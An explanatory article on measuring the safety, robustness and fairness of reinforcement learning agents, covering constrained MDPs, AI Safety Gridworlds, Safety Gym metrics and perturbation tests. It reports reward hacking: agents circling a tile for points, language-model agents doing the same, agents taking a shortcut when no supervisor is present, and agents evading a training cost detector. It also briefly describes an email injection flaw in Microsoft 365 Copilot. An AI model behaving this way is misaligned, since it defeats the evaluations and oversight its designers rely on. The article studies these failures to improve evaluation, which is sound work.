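# Evaluating the trustworthiness of reinforcement learning agents: safety, robustness and fairness

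## Why task reward does not measure trustworthiness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in the long run. Engineers have trained agents to control robots, time traffic signals, manage energy use and suggest medical treatments, and AI companies use the same family of methods in training language models.

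Researchers usually judge an agent by the average reward it collects. This is a fair test of whether the training worked, but a poor guide to whether a hospital or warehouse should use the agent. An agent can collect a great deal of reward while damaging things, breaking down as soon as conditions change, or serving some people and neglecting others.

### States, rewards and costs

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a probability for each starting state, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

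A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In current work it is usually a neural network. One complete run of the policy, from a starting state to an end, is an episode, and the reward added up over an episode is the return. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

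Here $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. At $\gamma = 1$, timing makes no difference. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all randomness, including the starting state, the transitions and any random choices the policy makes. Evaluators can't calculate this average exactly except in very small problems, so they estimate it by running the policy for a number of episodes and averaging the returns.

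In this formula, apart from discounting, only the reward function $r$ determines what counts toward $J$, so an event to which $r$ assigns no value is left out. The expectation applies to a single environment, with transition function $P$. The sum also combines all the reward, regardless of who benefits.

For harms, the usual remedy is a second signal. A cost function $c(s, a)$ records unsafe events or their severity, and a cost budget $\kappa$ says how much of it is acceptable. Adding both to an MDP gives a constrained Markov decision process:

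$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \kappa$$

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the same thing without symbols. One of several reward functions sets the objective, and the others restrict what policies can do. The budget in the formula applies to the average over episodes, so a policy can far exceed it in a few episodes and still comply. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also gives a stricter version, in which the cost of every step has to stay under the limit.

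In their survey, Xu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if its expected return is higher than that of the best policy within the cost budget. Suppose a delivery robot earns an average return of 50 by cutting through a busy corridor, where it bumps into someone twice per episode, and 40 by taking a longer, empty route. If the budget allows no collisions, the corridor policy is tempting, and a ranking by return puts it first. Xu and colleagues point out that in a task without tempting policies, one could maximize reward and ignore the constraint.

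A better reward function, such as one that already subtracts for bumps, may not solve the problem, because a single reward signal may not be able to express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines the view that it can, while *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that reward functions that depend only on state and action cannot in general express a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. Evaluators usually face a more ordinary difficulty, which is that the designer who wrote the reward left things out.

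### A score the agent cannot see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty an early formal treatment. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which the agent moves left, right, up or down. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal cell. Each environment has a reward function $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and scores the behavior the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they are the same but something makes the reward hard to obtain.

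In one specification problem, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can never get it out, while a slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it back. $R$ does not depend on where the box ends up, but $R^*$ subtracts 10 points if it ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

In another environment, the agent steers a boat around a track and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can instead spend the whole episode stepping off an arrow tile and back on again. Each repetition takes two steps and earns 3 points, minus 1 point per step. The agent's return then equals that of an agent that completes laps, although its performance, measured as net clockwise motion, is zero.

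Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the box and boat environments and two others, both algorithms learned to collect high reward while scoring badly on $R^*$, so an evaluator who looked only at returns would have passed all of these agents. In one of the other two environments, a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the agents took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

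Such a test grades the agent on something the agent never observes. Leike and colleagues raise the complaint that this is unfair, and answer that the mismatch is deliberate because real reward functions are incomplete in the same way. The complaint would matter more if the score were used to assign blame. But an evaluator wants to know what the agent will do to the box, and for that it hardly matters whether the agent could have known better.

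A more serious limitation is that $R^*$ was written for a toy problem, while in a real application the desired behavior is implicit and nobody has such a function. $R^*$ also combines task success and safety in a single number, so an agent that does nothing and causes no harm can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. An agent that saved more than ten steps by ruining the box would also score higher than one that left the box unharmed.

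The gridworlds remain in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports experiments on five of them, and Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned them into text so that language models could act in them. They trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the floor and did not show the gap between visible and hidden reward that appeared later. After training, the two largest models earned about 22 points of visible reward in the boat race by oscillating on one tile. Their hidden score ended near 0, while an agent that completes laps would get about 50. This is a small example of reward hacking, which means earning reward or a passing score without doing what the designers intended the task to require.

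Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether an unclear goal explained the failures in the boat race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which they had not trained further, that its goal was to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Ambiguity therefore explained a good part of that model's failure, but a sizeable shortfall remained.

### Changed conditions and unequal shares

In the box and boat examples, the reward omits harms and intentions. The lava environment of Leike and colleagues has an adequate reward function, but agents trained in it fail when the layout changes. The agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test version moves the bridge up or down by one cell. In the test version, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 and A2C −78.5, where about 40 is attainable. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire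 episode. The return under nominal conditions, meaning in the unchanged environment, did not predict these failures.

Leike and colleagues argue that training on reward affects robustness problems and specification problems differently. A more robust agent would collect more reward, so training pushes the agent to become more robust. But a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. If this is right, further training on reward should tend to fix robustness failures and leave specification failures alone or make them worse.

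The 2026 experiments only partly support the argument. Training on the visible reward worked in the lava environment at every model size, and it produced the gap in the boat race. But it also failed in an environment where $R$ and $R^*$ coincide. The agent there has to cross an island without entering the water, and models with up to 7 billion parameters mistook the water for the goal. Entering the water ends the episode and stops the loss of 1 point per step, so entering it quickly scored better than wandering for a long time, and training reinforced the mistake. A correct reward function gives an incentive to find the right behavior but does not guarantee that the agent ever tries it.

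Unequal effects on people resemble the specification problems, in that more reward can mean more inequality. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, attach groups of people to the states of an MDP. A function $g(s)$ equals 1 if state $s$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and the expected return of that group is

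$$V^{g}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\, g(s_t)\right]$$

Their test case is a small network with three groups of nodes. Each step at a node gives a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the node's group. The policy with the highest total return goes to a node that gives 0.3 and stays there, which leaves almost nothing for the other two groups. If every group must receive at least 0.04 per step on average, the policy has to spend at least 40% of its time at the nodes that give 0.1 and 20% at the node that gives 0.2, so the total cannot exceed 0.2 per step. Judged by return alone, the more even policy is a third worse. Eaton and colleagues found the same tendency as they raised the required minimum: the groups' rewards became equal and total reward fell. The network is artificial, and its rewards guarantee a conflict between total return and equality among groups, so the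 result cannot be used to estimate how much return would be lost in lending or health care. It does show that the policy with the highest return can be close to the worst for some of the people affected.

### Three criteria and their rivals

Each of these gaps needs its own criterion. Safety is how well a policy keeps harmful events within a stated cost budget. Robustness is how well the policy maintains acceptable return and cost under stated perturbations, which are changes a tester makes to the agent's observations, actions or environment. Fairness is how similar the policy's returns are for the different groups of people it affects.

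The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a strict form of fairness called return parity, under which the expected long-term rewards of two groups may differ by no more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$. According to *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most work on safe reinforcement learning bounds expected costs or risks, while work on fairness often limits the differences between groups. Some researchers use "fairness" in another sense. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026), for example, tests how evenly a team of artificial agents divides its reward among its members, so a fleet of robots could do well on that test while serving one neighborhood and ignoring another.

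All of these definitions depend on choices, such as the size of the budget, the range of perturbations and the list of groups. A claim that a policy is safe or fair is incomplete unless it specifies these choices.

Researchers also disagree about which properties belong under trustworthiness. Xu and colleagues chose robustness, safety and generalizability (good performance in environments unlike those of training). They call these properties intrinsic, assuming that people have already fixed their preferences and the setting, and leave explainability, privacy, ethics and fairness to a closing outlook. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey of AI in general, covers six dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, auditability and accountability, and environmental well-being. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers language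 models that plan and use tools. It pairs safety and robustness with privacy and system security, and treats fairness as context.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties is a weak reason to set fairness aside. The group return $V^g$ is an ordinary expected return with a membership label, and it can be defined within an MDP as easily as a cost can. Safety counts as intrinsic even though people outside the model choose the cost function and the budget, just as they choose the groups for fairness. Xu and colleagues themselves remark that generalizability can be regarded as robustness to uncertain dynamics, and the definition of robustness given above covers both.

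The reason for evaluating safety, robustness and fairness together is mainly practical. An evaluator can measure all three by running a policy, first under nominal conditions and then under perturbation, and recording the reward, the safety cost and who is affected. Privacy and explainability need other methods, such as trying to extract training data from the policy or studying what users understand from an explanation. They are no less important, since a policy could pass every test of safety, robustness and fairness and still leak a patient's records.

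### Trust, and what exactly is on trial

Trustworthiness is a property of a system in its setting, while trust is a person's attitude toward the system. Xu and colleagues conflate the two when they define trustworthiness in automation as a person's attitude that an automated agent will help achieve that person's goals in uncertain situations. On this definition, a good advertising campaign would make a robot more trustworthy even if the robot itself did not change. Xu and colleagues also warn of over-reliance and under-reliance, which presupposes the distinction, because people can rely on an agent too much only if they trust it more than it merits. Trust and trustworthiness can even move in opposite directions. Qi and colleagues note that explanations may inflate trust when they do not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

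The same network can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Given the same email, a model that only answers questions might at worst have produced a misleading sentence. The danger came from connecting a model to a company's mail and files, and Qi and colleagues conclude that an assessment must cover the whole system.

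An evaluation must also specify whether it concerns a trained policy or the algorithm that produced it. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with different seeds can produce policies that behave quite differently. When Çağatan and Zhao trained their 14-billion-parameter model on the island environment, one of three runs learned to reach the goal almost perfectly and the other two failed. This result does not show that the algorithm solves the task, but the two failures are not a reason to reject the successful policy.

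Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. Their averages therefore describe what the algorithms produce when training goes reasonably well, and somewhat overstate how well the algorithms perform overall. A researcher who recommends an algorithm needs results from many training runs, including the bad ones. The averages also do not describe any single policy, so a hospital about to install one particular network needs test episodes from that network.

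Evaluating an algorithm also means counting the harm it causes during training. Xu and colleagues distinguish safe deployment, where only the finished policy must respect the constraint, from safe exploration, where every intermediate policy must respect it too. In the 2017 island environment, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. This does no damage in a simulation, but the first step into the water would have destroyed a real robot that was not waterproof.

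## Measuring safety: costs, violations and severity

To measure how safely a policy behaves, an evaluator runs it for a number of episodes and adds up the cost in each one:

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)$$

These totals vary from episode to episode. Most safety measures summarize them in a single number, and the choice between two reasonable summaries can change which of two policies appears safer.

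### Averages, violation rates and the worst episodes

The most common summary is the expected cumulative cost, which is the average of $C$ over episodes:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th of $N$ test episodes. A constrained MDP limits this average to the budget $\kappa$. Training algorithms often discount later costs as they do later rewards, but discounting makes little sense in a test. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 would count for less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, defines the constraint with discounting but reports undiscounted costs.

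The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the cost exceeds a per-episode limit $\ell$:

$$\text{violation rate} = P_{\pi}(C > \ell)$$

Suppose Policy 1 has a cost of 0 in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 5, while Policy 2 has a cost of 5 in every episode.

| Measure | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5 | 5 |
| Violation rate, limit of 25 per episode | 5% | 0% |
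| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 100 | 5 |
| Violation rate, limit of 0 per episode | 5% | 100% |

Both policies easily meet an average budget of 25. Policy 2 looks safer under a per-episode limit of 25, but Policy 1 looks safer if any cost counts as a violation. The right choice depends on what a unit of cost stands for. If it is a second spent too close to a shelf, Policy 2's 5 seconds per run may be harmless, while Policy 1's 100 seconds in one run suggests that the robot got stuck. If it is a collision with a person, Policy 2 hits people in every run and Policy 1 in one run out of twenty.

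The average does put some limit on the violation rate. Because costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$P_{\pi}(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{J_c(\pi)}{\ell}$$

If episode costs are never negative and average 5, Markov's inequality implies that at most 20% of episodes can reach a cost of 25. As the average approaches 25, this upper bound approaches 100% and becomes uninformative. For example, a policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest averages 24.96, so it meets an average budget of 25 but exceeds a per-episode limit of 25 in nearly every episode.

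The violation rate has a blind spot of its own, since an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes the size of the excess into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $C_{(1)}$ is the highest cost in the sample, $C_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha N$$

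At $\alpha = 5\%$, this gives 100 for Policy 1 and 5 for Policy 2, as in the table. For Policy 1, the value falls to 50 at $\alpha = 10\%$, 25 at $\alpha = 20\%$, and 5, the ordinary average, at $\alpha = 100\%$. Whether Policy 1 meets a CVaR limit of 25 therefore depends on $\alpha$, so a CVaR cannot be interpreted without its $\alpha$.

A small $\alpha$ also requires many episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports the CVaR of the worst half of 10 test episodes, which is an average of five numbers, and the worst 5% would be less than one episode. *SHAPO* (2026) instead compares whole distributions of episode costs and reports that its training method reduces the number of episodes with very high costs.

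### When violations happen and how bad they are

For some harms, only the first violation matters, because a crashed drone does not fly on. The time to first violation is

$$\tau = \min\{t : c(s_t, a_t) > 0\}$$

If an episode ends without a violation, the evaluator learns only that $\tau$, the time of the first violation, is longer than the episode. Averaging $\tau$ over the episodes with a violation ignores those without one, so it is better to report the survival curve $S(t) = P(\tau > t)$, the share of episodes still free of violations after step $t$. The curve also shows how small risks add up. If each step independently carries a 0.1% chance of a violation, only about 37% of episodes get through 1,000 steps without one.

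A policy that does well on survival may not do well on a cost budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents under a survival constraint and then checks them against an ordinary budget on total cost. In one task where a robot car must press buttons, a simplified version of the method either exceeded the budget or lost its reward.

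Severity-weighted cost gives worse events a larger number. If $e_t$ is the event at step $t$ and $w(e_t)$ its weight, with a weight of 0 when nothing happens, the cost of an episode is

$$C_{\text{sev}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w(e_t)$$

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) builds such costs into tasks based on the video game *Doom*. The cost rises with the length of the fall when an agent climbs down into a cave, and with the number of bystanders harmed when an agent fires rockets at moving targets. CRAX uses both kinds of cost. A walking robot incurs a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard zone, but a robot that leaves the permitted area incurs a cost of 1 per step, however far it strays.

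Weights make a cost more informative only if someone can justify them. If a bump has a weight of 1 and an injury a weight of 100, a policy that injures one person scores better than a policy that causes 101 bumps. If an injury has a weight of 1,000, the policy that injures one person scores worse. An evaluator can make the choice of weights visible by reporting the number of events of each kind next to the weighted total.

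All the limits so far apply to an episode's total. A step limit instead requires

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le \kappa_{\text{step}} \quad \text{for every } t$$

Meeting a limit on the cost of each step doesn't guarantee meeting a limit on total cost, or vice versa. With a step limit of 1 and a total limit of 25, a single impact with a cost of 5 breaks the step limit but meets the total limit. A cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps meets the step limit but adds up to 40 times the total limit. The two limits are equivalent only when they are zero, because a total of zero requires a cost of zero at every step. Papers can easily blur the difference by training for one and testing for the other. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses information about the safety of individual states in training but tests average episode cost, and reports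 that its results do not show that the policy satisfies the constraint in every state.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of current practice goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. The release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains why the tasks keep cost separate from reward, using the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance, the pay may be high enough to make reckless driving worthwhile. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate as a constraint, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

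Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of three robots, Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo, has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box to a target. Its surroundings contain hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that it should not press. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route.

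The simulator can report a separate cost for each kind of object, but the standard tasks combine them into a single cost, which is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 at all other steps. The total cost therefore measures how long the robot behaves unsafely rather than how much damage it does. A robot that stands in a hazard zone for 25 steps has the same total cost as one that knocks into a different vase at each of 25 steps.

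Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at an average cost of 25 per episode, which allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps. They treated the budget as each system designer's choice and left it out of the tasks, but 25 has since become a convention. *SGPC* (2026) uses it as the default and adds stricter tests at 15 and 5, while the paper on offline learning uses 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for others. A policy with an average cost of 20 would be safe under a budget of 25 but unsafe under any of the stricter limits.

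To compare algorithms across tasks, Ray and colleagues divide the return by that of PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores costs. They also calculate the excess over the budget as a share of PPO's excess:

$$\text{normalized violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - \kappa)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - \kappa}$$

A value of 0 means the policy meets the budget, and a value of 1 means it exceeds the budget by as much as PPO does. Because of the maximum in the formula, an algorithm cannot make up for exceeding the budget in one task by staying far below it in another.

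Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the tasks and added robots, camera images, teams of agents, and races in which the robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost tied to its speed. Their tables also give return relative to PPO, but divide the cost by the budget, so 1 means exactly on budget and 0.5 means half the budget.

### Violations during training

The measures above describe a finished policy. Evaluating safe exploration also requires counting costs during training. Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the average training episode stays within budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, so a run with a cost rate of exactly 0.025 would contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

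Ray and colleagues concede that a training run in which cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a dangerous start can have little effect on the cost rate of a very long run. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken series of costly steps. A robot that touches a hot surface for 30 seconds straight is in more danger than one that touches it 60 times for a second each, although the brief touches produce a higher cost rate. In a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, the algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.17, about half the 0.33 of SAC-Lagrangian. But TRPO-Lagrangian did worse on all three versions of the new measure because its unsafe steps came in longer stretches.

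The same paper warns that agents may learn to end episodes early, which keeps the cost per episode low without making any step safer. Also reporting cost per step and episode length would reveal this.

An algorithm can aim for safety throughout training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proves that its algorithm turns a safe policy into another safe policy with a chosen probability, provided that it collects enough episodes before each update. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and applies to expected cost, so individual training episodes can still be unsafe.

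### What a budget costs in return

A common way to train within a budget is the Lagrangian method, which works like the adjustable collision fine. The algorithm maximizes

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - \kappa)$$

and raises the penalty $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the budget and lowers it while the cost is below. Across the 18 Safety Gym tasks with costs, PPO with this method almost eliminated the excess cost, with a normalized violation of 0.026, but kept only 24% of PPO's return. Another algorithm, CPO, kept 78% of the return, but its normalized violation was 0.593.

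Ji and colleagues found a better trade-off in the running tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and return by 45%. Cost averaged about half the budget across all six tasks, but this average hides a violation in the swimming task, where cost was 11% over budget. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, but in 6 of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of PPO's return.

Recent work shows the same trade-off between safety and return. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods and plain PPO, which ignores cost, on the eight CRAX tasks at three difficulty levels each. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 cases but had the highest return among the safe policies in only 2. P3O had the highest safe return in 8 cases but was safe in only 17. Plain PPO was safe in 3 cases and had the highest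 safe return in 2 of them.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two comparison methods reduced cost by 91% in a navigation task but kept 14% and 20% of the baseline's return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a budget of 20 in all its tasks, and every method's return fell to near zero in the box-pushing and button tasks. The paper concludes that budgets should depend on the difficulty of the task, so that differences between methods remain visible. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but a budget chosen for that purpose is not evidence that the permitted amount of harm is acceptable. A warehouse manager, for example, cannot allow more collisions just because the aisles are crowded.

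These figures also depend on the algorithms and settings used, so they don't show how much return an agent must give up to be safe. When Tomilin and colleagues changed a PPO setting unrelated to safety, the returns of three of the constrained methods rose from 25–34 to about 81 in the box-pushing task. In an example episode of their navigation task, PPO drove through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31. Some of the reported loss in return is therefore due to poor training, and better algorithms could recover it. The rest is unavoidable where the route with the highest return runs through a hazard.

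### The safe but useless policy

A robot that never moves will not knock over a vase. If standing still has no cost, the robot's average cost, violation rate, CVaR and severity-weighted cost are all zero, and it never has a first violation. No policy can do better on these measures, because none of them includes task performance.

Trained agents can have few safety violations while achieving almost nothing. On the six Safety Gym tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalized violation of only 0.021 but a normalized return of 0.0. The robot was capable of the tasks, since PPO without the constraint learned to walk and earned high returns. In the Safety-Gymnasium version of Doggo's navigation task, two algorithms had a cost of 0.00 and a return of 0.00, while CPO earned 30% of PPO's return at a cost of half the budget. An evaluator who looked only at cost would have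 ranked those two algorithms above CPO.

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the cost budget above every agent that does not, and compare return only among those that meet it. An idle robot therefore ranks above a useful one whose average cost of 26 exceeds the budget. That order may be right if the budget marks a real boundary between acceptable and unacceptable harm, but it doesn't justify buying the idle robot. A buyer needs a minimum return as well as a maximum cost, and can reject both robots because each fails one of these requirements.

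Dividing return by cost does not solve the problem. A policy that earns 1% of PPO's return and uses 0.1% of the cost budget has a ratio of 10, while a policy that earns 90% and uses the whole budget has a ratio of 0.9.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A moving obstacle can hit a stationary robot, and a car that stops on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. The cost function then has to cover harm from inaction, and the evaluator should run a do-nothing policy as a baseline instead of assuming that its cost is zero. There is also little evidence that more capable policies are safer. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behavior, reports that benchmarks which test safety separately from task success consistently show that policies completing more tasks are not safer.

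### Who decides that a violation occurred

In a simulator, the designer decides what counts as unsafe by writing the cost function, which can leave things out just as a reward function can. The easier navigation task with hazards in Safety Gym contains a vase that the robot can hit at no cost. A policy could therefore hit the vase in every episode and still get a perfect safety score.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the cost. They answer that people can teach cost functions by example, as they can reward functions, and that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, and it does not help with harms that nobody thought to prohibit.

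Outside a simulator, something also has to detect the event. Wan and colleagues call any such mechanism a verifier, and compare about 150 of them by who or what supplies the judgment:

- A person watches the robot or a recording.
- A program applies a written rule, such as a minimum distance from a person.
- A neural network judges the behavior, often from video.
- The robot's own model supplies a signal, such as how uncertain it is about its next action.

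They assess each group on availability (how easily, early and often its judgments can be obtained) and credibility (how much a good score reveals about the task). Signals that are easier to obtain tend to be harder to show credible. For example, a robot's uncertainty is easy to read, but the robot can be confident while making a mistake. A person's verdict is close to what people care about but hard to obtain.

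Written rules fit this pattern least well. Checking them in a simulator takes little effort and gives exact, repeatable results, because the program has the exact position of every object. One system in the survey, SafeManip, checks simulated runs against timed safety rules and records when each violation began and how long it lasted, so an evaluator can calculate the time to first violation. A real robot would have to estimate object positions from cameras and other sensors, and the checks would be only as reliable as those estimates.

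Errors in detection can easily swamp the quantity of interest. Suppose a policy truly violates a limit in 1% of episodes, and the detector catches 80% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 4% of clean episodes. The measured violation rate is then

$$0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.99 \approx 4.8\%$$

which is nearly five times too high, and about five out of six alarms are false. A detector with no false alarms would report 0.8% and make the policy look slightly safer than it is. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates, with the number of human labels behind each. They also point out that the labels themselves contain errors, which papers rarely report.

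The danger grows when the same detector supplies the cost during training. An agent penalized only for detected violations has an incentive to commit the ones that the detector misses, which is reward hacking with a cost signal. Error rates measured on ordinary recordings no longer apply, because training moves the agent toward the cases where the detector fails. Wan and colleagues found evidence of this effect in language models but no controlled measurement of it in robots. They suggest scoring the trained policy with several verifiers not used in training, and counting how many episodes these verifiers reject among those that the training verifier passed.

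## Measuring robustness: performance under changed conditions

A safety score from test episodes describes a policy in the environment where it was tested. Outside the laboratory, dust settles on a robot's camera, its motors wear out and people give it loads that the simulator never included. To measure robustness, an evaluator deliberately makes such changes and compares the policy's return and cost with those under nominal conditions.

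### Where a perturbation can enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models a perturbation as a function that alters one part of the loop between agent and environment. A tilde marks the altered quantity, and $P^0$ is the nominal transition function.

| Entry point | Formal object | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state | $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$ | A worn sensor reads every distance 10 cm too long |
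| Observed reward | $\tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t)$ | A jammed counter misses some of the delivered parcels |
| Action | $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$ | A weak battery reduces the force of the motors |
| Dynamics | $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$, with $P \neq P^0$ | A wet floor lowers friction |

A false observation does not change the true state, which still determines the next state, but the policy chooses its action for $\tilde{s}_t$. A robot with the worn sensor drives into a shelf because the sensor overestimates the distance to it. On a wet floor, by contrast, the sensor measures the distance correctly, but the robot slides into the shelf.

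A false reward cannot affect a policy that has stopped learning, because the policy no longer uses the reward. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore perturb the reward only during training and then test the policy under nominal conditions. This test measures how robust the training algorithm is to false rewards, so it is relevant to a deployed policy only if that policy continues to learn.

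Chen and colleagues add two more entry points. One is delay, in which the environment executes a command from several steps earlier, $\tilde{a}_t = a_{t-\delta}$, or the policy receives an old observation. The other is a change of appearance or meaning, such as different lighting or a goal in a new place. The scheme extends beyond robots to adversarial opponents in Go, and to paraphrased instructions and tool faults for language-model agents.

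### Noise, shifts and adversaries

Perturbations at the same entry point can be random, systematic or adversarial. Random noise is drawn anew at every step, for example $\tilde{s}_t = s_t + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A systematic shift stays the same, as when a sensor always reads 0.1 too high or gravity is 20% stronger throughout an episode. An adversary chooses the perturbation that does the most damage within a limit, such as any $\tilde{s}_t$ that differs from $s_t$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each component.

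A policy may cope well with sensor noise but fail under a much smaller constant shift in the readings, because it can average out the noise. If the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 readings of the same quantity has an error of about 0.01. A constant shift of 0.1 remains 0.1 after any number of readings.

Adversarial tests are useful even when nobody is attacking the agent. If the evaluator knows the range of possible conditions but not how likely each one is, these tests show how badly the agent could perform. The adversary can also try to raise cost instead of lowering return, and a policy that resists one of these attacks may not resist the other.

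### The worst case over an uncertainty set

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the perturbations that an evaluator wants to allow for. In their survey, Xu and colleagues give the usual objective of robust reinforcement learning as

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, U)$$

where $U$ can stand for perturbed observations, actions, rewards or transitions. If $\mathcal{U}$ is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition functions, the problem is a robust Markov decision process. An evaluator already has a policy and needs only the inner part, its worst-case return:

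$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game against an opponent called Nature. In the basic version, Nature picks one transition function before the episode begins and cannot change it afterwards. One example amounts to a choice between two doors. The same door leads to a reward of 1 on every trip and the other leads to nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ its worst-case return is 24.9. A policy with memory can choose at random on the first trip, see the result and use the correct door from then on, which raises the worst-case return to 49.3.

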